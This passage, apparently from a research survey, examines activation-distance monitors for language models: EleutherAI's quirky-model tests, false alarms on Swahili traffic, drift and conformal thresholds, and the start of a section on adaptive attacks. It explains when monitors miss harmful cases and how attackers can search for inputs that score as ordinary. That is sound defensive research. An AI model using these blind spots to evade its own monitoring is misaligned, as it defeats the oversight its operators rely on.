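| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 0.915 | – | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
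| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.583 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.637 | 0.386 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. On Llama, the local outlier factor did much better on arithmetic, averaging 0.967 over the five arithmetic tasks and 0.556 over the other five. Johnston and colleagues also averaged each task's score over all the methods that used only the reference set. On Llama, these averages ranged from 0.415 to 0.529 for the non-arithmetic tasks, which is about as good as guessing.

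Quantum entropy's lead would probably shrink in real use. Suppose Bob cases lie four standard deviations from Alice cases in some direction. If they make up a share $p$ of the test data, they add $16p(1-p)$ to a variance that would otherwise be 1. With equal numbers of each, the variance rises to 5 and the direction is easy to find. If only one case in 10,000 is harmful, the variance rises to 1.0016. The method also benefits from Bob following one rule per task. EleutherAI points out that real anomalies might each be of a new type.

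Some of the failures on Llama are weak evidence about monitoring, because Llama never learned Bob's rule for the hemisphere, sentence-implication and science tasks, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their published averages include them. Without these three tasks, the local outlier factor's average on Llama rises to 0.843, almost the same as on Mistral.

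Llama did learn Bob's rule on the remaining two, city populations and sentiment, but the local outlier factor scored 0.581 and 0.488. In a later update, EleutherAI concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The group then made the work a lower priority.

### Detecting the name instead of the rule

EleutherAI's first study of quirky models, in December 2023, reported an average AUROC of 0.95. Every normal prompt in that study contained the name Alice, and every anomalous one contained the name Bob. A monitor could therefore score perfectly by detecting whether "Alice" was in the prompt, without detecting anything about how the model chose its answer.

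To test this explanation, Johnston and colleagues applied the same Mahalanobis monitor to Mistral with one name per group and with many. The extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and made it much worse on many tasks. The 2023 detector, which used probes trained to predict the model's answers, also lost accuracy, even though EleutherAI had thought a good probe would ignore the name.

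Even with many names, the monitors may have detected which group a name belonged to more than the use of a faulty rule. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ, so Bob cases stood out at least as clearly when his answer was right. On modular addition, Mistral behaved much the same for both groups, but the monitors still separated them almost perfectly.

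A monitor that detects the context in which a model misbehaves could raise an alarm before the model gives a wrong answer. This only works if the context clearly changes the activations, as an unfamiliar group of names does. A model that sometimes reasons badly about ordinary requests might show no such change.

### An unplanned shift in the answers

Johnston and colleagues meant the test questions to be harder than the reference questions, but in two tasks the balance of true and false answers changed too. In the science task, the right answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. In the population task, all of Alice's easy questions had the answer "true" and none of the hard ones did.

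In both tasks, then, almost none of the normal cases given to a monitor before the test had the answer "false", but nearly all of those in the test did. If the activations strongly reflect the answer, Alice's hard questions will also look unusual, and Bob's will no longer stand out. This may explain why no method did well on the science task, even on Mistral, which had learned Bob's rule.

The same shift did little damage to detection on the population task with Mistral, where the local outlier factor scored 0.987. In EleutherAI's plots of the layer 16 activations, Alice and Bob cases separated along the direction of greatest variance, while easy and hard Alice cases separated along the next one. This suggests that detection still worked because the difference between the names was larger than the shift in the normal cases and lay in another direction.

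### Different detectors, the same misses

Johnston and colleagues tried several descriptions of the reference set on Llama that are more flexible than the Mahalanobis distance, with little success. This suggests that the crudeness of the Mahalanobis distance is not the main problem.

One method used a sparse autoencoder to count the features that were active in a new case but in none of the reference examples. Its average AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. The two scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers.

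Another test used a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from a complicated distribution to a simple one. After the mapping, the Mahalanobis distance again scored 0.737 on average, and its score on each task was close to its score without the mapping. The density that the flow assigned to each case scored only 0.581. EleutherAI suggests that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the activations away from those the flow was trained on. The mapping hardly changed the Mahalanobis ranking, although Le Lan and Dinh proved that a reversible mapping can reorder the cases almost arbitrarily.

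A different measurement caught some of the misses. Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference between "yes" and "no" would change if they replaced the output of each attention head, one of the components in a layer, with its average. They then looked for cases where these effects, rather than the activations, were unusual. On Mistral's sentence-implication task, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on the activations and 0.957 on the effects. On the sentiment task, it scored higher on the activations (0.658) than on the effects (0.432).

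The Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on effects had a correlation of 0.60, lower than the correlation between two distance scores. Simple ways of combining activations and effects still didn't help. In EleutherAI's first set of results, the Mahalanobis distance on activations alone averaged 0.871 on Mistral, somewhat higher than in the later paper. Joining activations and effects into one vector gave 0.850, and averaging their scores gave 0.843.

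### How far apart the two groups were

The best predictor of detection was the distance between the average Alice case and the average Bob case. For each layer, EleutherAI computed

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)} ,$$

where the $\mu$ are the two groups' mean activations and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the test cases. A separation of 0.01 means that the two means are only a tenth as far apart as a typical case is from the overall mean. At 0.1, they are about a third as far apart.

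Johnston and colleagues found that no monitor performed well when separation was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. The science task was the notable exception above 0.1, perhaps because of the shift in its answers. Separation was generally lower in Llama than in Mistral.

Groups with distant means are easier to tell apart, but a defender can't compute the separation without examples of the anomaly. The variance of the model's outputs can be computed without such examples, but it is a poor substitute because it explained only 21% of the variation in separation.

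How strongly a model had learned Bob's rule did not reliably predict how well detection worked either. Larger differences in behaviour went with better detection on Llama (correlation 0.75), but only weakly on Mistral (0.15). Even on Llama, detection was poor for the sentiment task despite a large difference in behaviour.

### Cases close to the reference set

Research on out-of-distribution detection distinguishes far cases, which differ from the reference set in style and content, from near cases, which resemble it. If the reference set is CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, house numbers are far and CIFAR-100's pictures are near. Ren and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance often failed on near cases. On DNA sequences, the hardest case they tried, its AUROC was 0.531. Their relative Mahalanobis distance raised this to 0.690, which still misses many cases.

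Language models clearly show the same pattern. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tested RoBERTa, a text model from 2019, without any further training, using posts from online discussion groups as the reference set. The Mahalanobis distance separated these posts from texts from other sources, such as film reviews or picture captions, with an AUROC of 1.000 on six of seven collections and 0.990 on the seventh.

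They then split one collection of news items by subject, using some subjects as the reference set and treating the rest as unfamiliar. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.550. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar items, it missed 94% of the unfamiliar ones. The kNN score did better, with an AUROC of 0.816, but it still missed 85%.

The difference arose because RoBERTa's activations reflected the kind of text much more than its subject. Texts from one source formed a single cluster well away from the others, but within the news collection, familiar and unfamiliar subjects overlapped heavily.

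Many harmful conversations differ from harmless ones no more than news articles on one subject differ from those on another. Both may be polite requests to the same assistant, with answers in the same format. An AUROC near 1 at detecting texts from another source is therefore little evidence that a monitor can detect such harmful conversations.

### How fine-tuning changes what stands out

Fine-tuning can make a monitor better at detecting near cases and worse at detecting far ones. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the reference texts by subject, then measured detection again.

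| Reference set and unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after | kNN, before | kNN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items; news items on other subjects | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |
| Discussion posts; sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |

To classify news, the network had to separate the subjects into clusters, and many items on new subjects fell between them. The same training broke up the single cluster that the discussion posts had formed. Texts from other sources then fell in the gaps, closer to some of the posts than before.

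Longer training can also weaken detection. With a procedure that first trained the model further to predict the reference texts, the Mahalanobis distance detected the sentence pairs with an AUROC of 0.955 after one pass through the training data and 0.919 after ten. Ren and colleagues saw a larger decline on DNA sequences, from 0.662 partway through training to 0.531 at the end, even though the network's test accuracy on its own task rose from 82.2% to 85.7%.

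Fine-tuning also helped with near cases in their other experiments. Fine-tuning a language model on the requests an assistant supports raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC for detecting unsupported requests from 0.755 to 0.979. For an image model with CIFAR-100 as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.672 to 0.944. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that don't help to distinguish the classes, leaving fewer irrelevant directions to obscure the useful ones.

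The benefit depends on what the fine-tuning teaches. Fine-tuning on subject labels helped Uppaal and colleagues because the unfamiliar items differed in subject. Fine-tuning on safety labels may similarly help to distinguish harmful cases. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues found that distances worked better in a guard model's activations than in those of the same network before its safety training. Training that rewards only correct code or satisfied users does not directly push the network to separate an honest answer from a deceptive one that looks just as good.

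### Unfamiliar inputs with weak activations

The Mahalanobis distance can also miss unfamiliar inputs for a reason unrelated to their subject. Müller and Hein studied a strong image classifier whose activation vectors varied greatly in length, both between and within classes. Pictures with short vectors got low distances whether or not they were familiar. Many unfamiliar pictures produced short vectors, so the monitor accepted them.

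A monitor may pass a plain black picture as ordinary, even though it looks nothing like a photograph of an animal, because a picture with so little variation often produces weak activations. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the activation vectors of unfamiliar pictures, and got worse when they shortened them.

Normalising each vector, by dividing it by its length, removes most of the problem. One test used 17 kinds of artificial image that should be easy for any monitor to detect, and counted a failure when a monitor missed more than 10% of the images of one kind. In three different models, the Mahalanobis distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds before normalisation and on none afterwards.

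The gain was smaller on real photographs. With monitors set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar pictures, the average share of unfamiliar pictures missed across 44 models fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Unfamiliar pictures close to the reference set were still harder to catch. In one of the better models, the normalised monitor missed only 1.3% of a collection of plant pictures, but 46.9% of a collection chosen to resemble the familiar classes.

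A more accurate model can be harder to monitor. In one test, before normalisation, the monitor missed 58.2% of the unfamiliar pictures when it used a model with 87.1% accuracy on its own task, and 31.3% when it used a model with 84.5% accuracy. The second model's vectors varied much less in length. A developer who chooses a model for its accuracy could therefore end up with a worse monitor without noticing.

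### Plainly worded harmful requests

Two studies from 2026 tested language models on harmful requests. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measured how activations change from each layer to the next. Their monitor scores each change by a simplified Mahalanobis distance, using 200 ordinary instructions as the reference set, and combines the scores across all layers. As a control for their main experiments, they gave each model 100 harmful requests without any trick or disguise.

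| Model | Harmful requests flagged | False-alarm rate | AUROC | AUROC of a detector trained on labelled harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 13.0% | 0.647 | 0.986 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 16.5% | 0.805 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% | 17.0% | 0.842 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 22.0% | 0.937 | 0.981 |

On Llama 3, the monitor flagged harmful requests only about twice as often as harmless ones. The trained detector used the same model's activations and separated the two almost perfectly, so the difference was present in the activations, but the distance score gave it too little weight. The trained detector's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and it could have learned to tell the datasets apart.

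Min and colleagues suggest that harmful content is easier to distinguish in larger models. The results for the two Qwen models support this, as does Bai and colleagues' earlier finding that detection improved with size. But only one pair of models in the table differs mainly in size, and the larger one also had more false alarms. In EleutherAI's experiments, the more capable model was harder to monitor. Larger models can also miss subtler failures. Feng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter guard model caught under 4% of false claims about tools, even with a distance score.

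The other study had better results with much smaller models. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found the main direction along which the activations of 200 safe prompts varied, then measured the angle between that direction and each new prompt's activations. This angle detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.937 in six variants of two models with under a billion parameters each.

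Unexpectedly, the angles of the harmful prompts were packed about nine times more tightly than those of the safe prompts. The harmful prompts lay farther from the main direction than most safe prompts in one model and closer to it in the other. A score that flags only large angles would have failed on the second model, so Llorente-Saguer used one that can flag both unusually large and unusually small angles.

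This tight packing is probably due partly to the test collections, where harmful requests are often short and similarly worded. Ganguly and colleagues had a related problem when they applied a Gaussian mixture score directly to text embeddings. Its AUROC was between 0.625 and 0.728 on six collections of toxic text, but on five of six collections of harmful requests, the harmful ones scored as more ordinary than the safe ones. Unlike toxic posts, harmful requests can read like any other request to an assistant.

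### What predicts a miss

Monitors are most likely to miss a harmful case when it shares the topic and format of the reference set. The news items are the clearest example, because the source stayed the same while the subject changed, and detection fell from near perfect to near chance. Developers can partly judge this risk in advance. If the reference set consists of ordinary coding sessions, a request about poisons will probably stand out, but working code with a hidden security hole probably won't. MOOD's monitors caught almost none of that kind of code.

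Monitors are also likely to miss harmful cases when the network represents the relevant difference only faintly. This is harder to judge from the model's behaviour, because a faint difference can still change what the model does. Llama gave different answers to Alice and Bob about the sentiment of a text, but the distance between its activations in the two cases was too small for the monitors to use. Training can enlarge the difference by teaching the network to make that distinction, or shrink it by rewarding only something else.

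A developer can't measure whether a harm that nobody has seen would look unusual in the activations. The nearest substitute is to train a copy of the model to misbehave in a known way on ordinary-looking tasks, as EleutherAI did, and check whether the monitor flags it. A monitor that passes this test might still miss other harms, since the same detectors that were nearly perfect on Llama's arithmetic were close to guessing on its questions about cities. Failure would be more informative, because it would reveal at least one kind of misbehaviour that the monitor can't detect even when nobody is trying to evade it.

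## Do harmless changes in use set off the alarm?

A monitor that caught every kind of misbehaviour would still be of little use if it also flagged everyone who used the model in a new way. Harmless changes in use are common. A company opens its assistant to users in another country, an app starts sending requests in a new format, or customers start using a coding assistant to plan holidays. Each of these changes can raise a reference-set monitor's scores.

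### A change of language

Feng and colleagues tested one such change by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The originals came from the same distribution as the conversations used to set the alarm threshold, so only the language was new. The table shows results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Average recall on harmful conversations | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
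|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a language model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

If a share $p$ of harmless traffic moves to Swahili, the monitor with the Mahalanobis distance flags

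$$(1-p)\times 1\% + p \times 98.4\%$$

of all harmless conversations. With a tenth of traffic in Swahili, this is about 10.7%. A service with a million harmless conversations would get 107,400 false alarms instead of 10,000, and 98,400 of them would come from Swahili speakers. Even 1% of traffic in Swahili would roughly double the number of alarms. Adding the 20 Swahili examples to the reference set brings the total down to about 1.7%, but Swahili conversations are still more than seven times as likely to be flagged as English ones.

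The guard model raised no false alarms on the 500 Swahili conversations, apparently because it gives lower scores to Swahili text. If it flagged Swahili at the same 1% rate as English, it would raise five false alarms on average, and the chance of raising none would be below 1%. It might also give lower scores to harmful Swahili text, but Feng and colleagues had no harmful Swahili conversations to test this on.

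Two features of the monitor help explain the 98.4%. If nearly all the reference conversations are in English, they vary little in the direction that separates English from Swahili, so even a modest shift in that direction produces a very large Mahalanobis distance. The weight on that distance also contributes, because Feng and colleagues' rule for choosing it doesn't account for false alarms on unfamiliar harmless conversations.

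The monitor that prompts a language model to rate its certainty about a conversation's safety gained 2.4 points of recall and raised almost no false alarms on Swahili. The Mahalanobis distance gained 6.0 points of recall. An operator who expects many new kinds of users might reasonably prefer the smaller gain to avoid false alarms.

### Stable detection in fourteen languages

*Trust the Typical* seems to report the opposite result. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3, which compares text embeddings with those of safe prompts, on toxic prompts in 14 languages. The AUROC of its support-vector version ranged only from 0.977 in Russian to 0.982 in Portuguese. The AUROC of DuoGuard, a guard model, varied more, from 0.825 in Russian to 0.993 in French, though it beat T3 in five languages, including English. On a second collection, which added Arabic, the Gaussian-mixture version of T3 ranged from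 0.947 to 0.960. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the performance of a model trained only on safe English text varies by less than 2% across languages.

That figure describes variation in AUROC, not in false alarms. The test behind it used different harmful prompts for each language but the same 30,000 safe prompts from the OpenAssistant collection. Feng and colleagues instead changed the language of the safe conversations and kept the harmful ones in English. A detector that flagged every non-English prompt would fail their Swahili test completely. But if all the safe prompts in the first test were in English, the same detector would have a perfect AUROC there in 13 of the 14 languages.

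T3 cannot be detecting only foreign languages, because its AUROC on toxic English prompts was 0.980. But language may still affect its score. In another experiment, Ganguly and colleagues added a short safety analysis, written by a language model, before each prompt. The support-vector version's AUROC then fell to 0.791 in English but stayed above 0.94 in every other language. They found that the analysis was often written partly in the prompt's own language, which made the embeddings less consistent. One explanation for the gap is that foreign-language text still stood out after toxic English became harder to tell from safe English.

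T3 may also raise fewer false alarms than the Mahalanobis monitor because one of its three embedding models, BGE-M3, is multilingual. Developers train such models to place translations close together, so a harmless Swahili prompt might be embedded near its English equivalent. Feng and colleagues' guard model was not trained this way.

The reference data may have helped too. OpenAssistant's collection contains conversations in many languages, and the description of the multilingual test doesn't mention removing the non-English ones. If they remained, T3's reference set included safe text in some of the languages tested. But T3's scores depend on the rest of the batch, so several hundred harmless Swahili prompts arriving together could make one another look abnormal. To settle the question, someone would need to run T3 on harmless prompts in each language, including languages missing from its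 reference set.

### Changes of style, format and task

Image researchers distinguish new content from familiar content in a new style. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a detector should flag only the new content. If a classifier learned from photographs of dogs, for example, the detector should accept a painting of a dog. Earlier tests had usually left out such pictures or counted them as unfamiliar. Existing detectors did much worse when Yang and colleagues counted these pictures as familiar. The later benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) found a similar drop with ImageNet, so the problem also occurs with large datasets.

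Their remedy resembles the relative Mahalanobis distance. They estimate how common a picture's features are overall, then discount how common its style is. If content and style are independent,

$$\log p(\text{content}, \text{style}) - \log p(\text{style}) = \log p(\text{content}) .$$

Suppose a painting shows an ordinary dog in a style 1,000 times rarer than a typical photograph's. A plain density monitor gives the painting a density 1,000 times lower than a photograph of the same dog, but subtracting the log-density of the style features cancels this factor. The method depends on finding features that capture only style.

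Deciding what counts as mere style is harder for language models. Some of the jailbreaks in Feng and colleagues' benchmark are harmful requests written in a simple cipher. The cipher changes the request's form but not its meaning, yet it is also what makes the request stand out. A monitor that ignored all changes of form would lose that signal.

A designer can make a monitor less sensitive to format by choosing which tokens it reads. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a numbered list of options, for instance to identify what a customer wants. Its kNN score used activations averaged over the customer's message and left out the options, so reordering or rewording the options did not change the distance. The monitor flagged none of these cases as unfamiliar. It also flagged none when the researchers removed the correct option, leaving only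 wrong answers.

Changes of task can cause as many false alarms as changes of language. Ganguly and colleagues report that, with mathematics problems as the reference set, nearly all methods could detect questions about philosophy, literature or cooking, often with near-perfect AUROCs. They present this as a success because the goal is to keep a mathematics assistant on topic. But a monitor meant to detect harm would be wrong to flag these questions, and this result means it would flag almost all harmless requests for recipes.

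### Adding reviewed examples to the reference set

Feng and colleagues argue that false alarms of this kind are easy to fix. A developer reviews a few of the flagged conversations, confirms that they are harmless and adds them to the reference set. The formula for the Mahalanobis distance explains why 20 examples can have such a large effect in a reference set of many thousands.

Suppose Swahili conversations lie $\delta$ standard deviations from the mean along one direction, and that after the repair they make up a small share $\varepsilon$ of the reference set. They raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about $1 + \varepsilon\delta^2$. A Swahili conversation's squared distance along it therefore falls from $\delta^2$ to about

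$$\frac{\delta^2}{1+\varepsilon\delta^2} ,$$

which can never exceed $1/\varepsilon$, however far away the conversation is. With 20 Swahili examples in a reference set of 40,000, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0005. If $\delta$ is 100, the squared distance along this direction falls from 10,000 to about 1,670. Suppose the other directions together contribute 3,600, as they might for an ordinary conversation. The total distance then falls from about 117 to 73, which is inside the range of 50 to 100 that is typical of these monitors.

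The repair's main drawback also follows from the formula. The repair discounts deviations in that direction for every conversation, whatever its content, so a harmful Swahili conversation gets the same reduction as a harmless one. Because a Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, a case 100 standard deviations out in the opposite direction gets the same reduction too, even though it resembles none of the reviewed examples.

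Recall stayed at 44.8% after the repair, but Feng and colleagues measured it only on their original harmful sets, none of which was in Swahili. Before the repair, the monitor would probably have flagged most harmful Swahili conversations along with nearly all the harmless ones. If it can't distinguish between them, then out of ten harmful conversations it would flag about ten before the repair and about one after. The guard model would have to catch the rest, and its recall in Swahili is unknown.

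A kNN monitor would limit the damage, because each added example makes only its own surroundings look familiar. Conversations on the opposite side of the reference set would still look suspicious. But this monitor needs more examples to adapt. With $k = 50$, 20 Swahili examples would be too few to make another Swahili conversation look normal.

The test may also make the repair look easier than it would be in practice. Machine translations share quirks that native speakers' messages lack. For example, the benchmark includes a knock-knock joke whose pun is lost in translation. Twenty translated examples may therefore cover real Swahili conversations less well than they cover other translations. Somebody who reads the language must also check each addition, because accepting a harmful example by mistake makes the monitor less likely to flag similar harms.

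### Resetting the threshold

An operator could instead leave the reference set alone and raise the threshold until the total number of alarms is tolerable. This works badly when the new traffic scores far higher than the old.

Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless English conversations, 2 for harmful English ones and 4.5 for harmless Swahili ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless English conversations, 37% of the harmful English ones and 98.5% of the harmless Swahili ones. If a tenth of harmless traffic is in Swahili, the operator has to raise the threshold to about 5.8 to bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 1%. The monitor then catches fewer than one in 10,000 harmful English conversations, and nearly all the false alarms still come from Swahili speakers.

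Separate thresholds for each language would avoid this loss of recall in English, but they need more data than the repair to the reference set. The highest threshold that 20 Swahili examples can justify is the highest score among them. If new conversations resemble those 20, a new one has a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of exceeding that score. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples.

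Small samples caused problems for Saeed and colleagues, who set a separate threshold for each task from 160 labelled cases. Their models answered a case only if its estimated risk of error was below the threshold, which was meant to keep the error rate among answers below 10%. The larger of their two main models met this target on requests to a general assistant, answering 67% of them and getting 3.5% of those answers wrong. On financial news, it answered only 7% of cases and got 27% of those wrong.

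### Testing batches for drift

An operator can reset a threshold or add examples in time only if they notice that use has changed. A drift test checks for such changes by comparing a batch of recent conversations with the reference set. It is easier to detect a change across a batch than to decide whether one conversation is abnormal, because small differences add up.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran such tests on the scores that safety classifiers give to prompts. The main test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

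$$D = \max_s \, \lvert F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s) \rvert ,$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. An alarm goes off when $D$ for the last 100 or 200 prompts exceeds a limit set on harmless streams. When Leong switched streams from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, all 800 eventually set off an alarm. In 87% of the runs, the alarm came after the switch and a matching harmless stream stayed quiet.

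The same test raises more false alarms when harmless prompts are more varied. Leong mixed prompts from five sources, including ordinary chat, code and creative writing, and removed any that the classifier scored as unsafe. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing was the main cause, since the classifier had scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe and the rest still had a different pattern of scores. Resetting the alarm threshold on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. This fix requires a representative sample of traffic known to be harmless, and a new sample whenever the mixture changes.

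A drift test can also miss changes that matter to users. If a tenth of recent conversations switch to a language that scores above everything in the reference set, $D$ rises to only about 0.1. In one of Leong's simulations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of the prompts came from the new distribution. But if a tenth of traffic were in Swahili, Feng and colleagues' monitor would raise almost eleven times as many alarms, so an operator could notice the change by counting them.

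Distances between activations can also be used to detect drift. Saeed and colleagues added up evidence from successive kNN scores and signalled drift when the total crossed a limit. When all the new inputs came from another domain, the test detected the change in 97% of streams with their smaller model and 98% with their larger one, after about 12 inputs. It raised false alarms in 5% to 6% of streams without any change. But when only the frequencies of the correct answers changed, it detected at most 1% of the changes, because each input still looked ordinary. A rise in harmful requests could also go unnoticed if each request resembled normal use.

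Even a correct drift alarm doesn't show whether the change is harmful. The larger model's accuracy fell from 91% to 86% when it was switched to requests that often matched none of the options, and to between 56% and 71% when it was switched to other domains. The kNN test detected both kinds of change 98% of the time. Distance also predicted individual mistakes at or near chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models. Someone therefore has to examine the new cases before deciding whether to add them to the reference set.

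### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate and make no assumption about the shape of the scores. To keep false alarms below a rate $\alpha$, one sorts the scores of $n$ harmless calibration cases and sets the threshold at the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

counting from the lowest. With 2,160 cases and a rate of 1%, this is the 2,140th score. If a new harmless case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 2,161. It therefore lands above the threshold with a probability of at most 21 in 2,161, or 0.97%.

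A conformal threshold's guarantee on the false-alarm rate fails if new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. A threshold calibrated on English conversations would not prevent false alarms on Swahili ones. Even when the distributions match, the guarantee applies only on average. If a tenth of both the calibration cases and the new traffic is in Swahili, the monitor could flag 10% of Swahili conversations and no English ones and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 1%.

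Reweighting is meant to extend the guarantee to new traffic. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how common such cases are now divided by how common they were before. If Swahili rises from 1% of traffic to 10%, each Swahili calibration case gets a weight of 10 and each English one a weight of about 0.91. But reweighting can't account for the added Swahili traffic if the calibration set has no Swahili cases.

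Leong found that reweighting often failed in practice. In these tests, a safety classifier can label a prompt "safe", "unsafe" or both, and coverage is the share of prompts whose labels include the correct one. The target was 90%. The table shows coverage when the prompts changed to reworded harmful requests or to a public collection of jailbreaks.

| Classifier | Before the change | Reworded requests | Reworded, after reweighting | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, after reweighting |
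|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 69.0% | 76.5% |

Reweighting helped DeBERTa a great deal, but it never added more than 10 percentage points for the other three classifiers, even in a third test with adversarial inputs. Leong traced the failure to how the method estimates the weights. It trains a simple classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their activations. With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred prompts, that classifier separated the two groups perfectly and classified every calibration case as unlike the new traffic. All the weights then fell to the minimum allowed value, and because they were equal, the reweighting had almost no effect.

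The classifier can find differences even when use hasn't changed. Leong split ordinary prompts into two random groups and trained the classifier to tell them apart by their Text-Moderation activations. It was right on 94% of the training prompts but did little better than chance on new ones.

Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions prevented the collapse on the jailbreaks. Coverage rose by 33 points for Llama Guard, to 88.5%, and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma, to 89.5%. Leong did not measure whether this restored coverage under the other changes. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both classifiers. Reducing the dimensions also discards information, which could include the differences a monitor needs.

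These experiments are a harsh test, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Reweighting assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same, and a harmless calibration set doesn't show how the classifier scores harmful prompts. A harmless change of language would be a fairer test in that respect, but it could still cause the same collapse, because English and Swahili activations are probably easy to tell apart.

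Saeed and colleagues tested conformal prediction sets without reweighting. Their models answered only when the set contained a single option, and the target was again an error rate of 10%. Errors among the answers exceeded the target in 14 of 27 tests with the smaller model and 9 of 27 with the larger one. Part of the reason is that the conformal guarantee covers how often the sets contain the correct option, which doesn't limit the error rate among sets with a single option. A method that set its threshold directly from errors among the answers, combined with a better measure of uncertainty, exceeded the target in only 5 tests with the smaller model and 3 with the larger one.

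When Saeed and colleagues lowered the target to 5% and set thresholds using only familiar cases, their full system never exceeded the target on changed inputs. But the smaller model achieved this by refusing to answer any of those inputs, and the larger one answered only 1.4% of them.

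## Can inputs be chosen that keep the activations ordinary?

Users who write in Swahili raise a monitor's score without meaning to. An attacker who knows about the monitor can try to keep the score low by searching for harmful inputs that it rates as ordinary. The monitor's resistance to this attack depends on the lowest score that any usable harmful input can get, and an average over a test collection is a poor guide to that minimum.

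Suppose one in a thousand wordings of a harmful request scores below the alarm threshold. The monitor's recall would be 99.9% in a test on wordings written without the monitor in mind. Someone who could see the scores and tried 5,000 random wordings would still have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that scores below the threshold.

### A detector that seemed to hold

Ma and colleagues tested their LID detector against standard attacks and also against one that took the LID score into account, starting from 1,000 normal pictures. When the detector used the LID at a single layer, this second attack failed on 100% of the handwritten digits, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 97.2% of the house numbers. When it used every layer, the attack always failed. They concluded that targeting the LID score did not make detection any harder. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later overturned this claim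 of robustness in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

The original figures may have been accurate but misleading. The attack would fail 100% of the time if no suitable pictures existed, but also if they existed and the search was too weak to find them. A failed attack is therefore evidence only about that attack. Ma and colleagues were more cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they wrote that LID was mainly meant to characterise adversarial pictures, and that they had used the standard attacks with default settings instead of looking for the strongest versions.

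The theory of LID also leaves room for evasion. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) derives upper and lower limits for the LID of an altered point and finds that the lower limit tends to rise with the size of the alteration. This helps explain why the standard attacks stood out. But both limits are lowest when the alteration moves the point towards a harmless example, and a small alteration need not raise the LID much, so an attacker can look for exceptions to the tendency.

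### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

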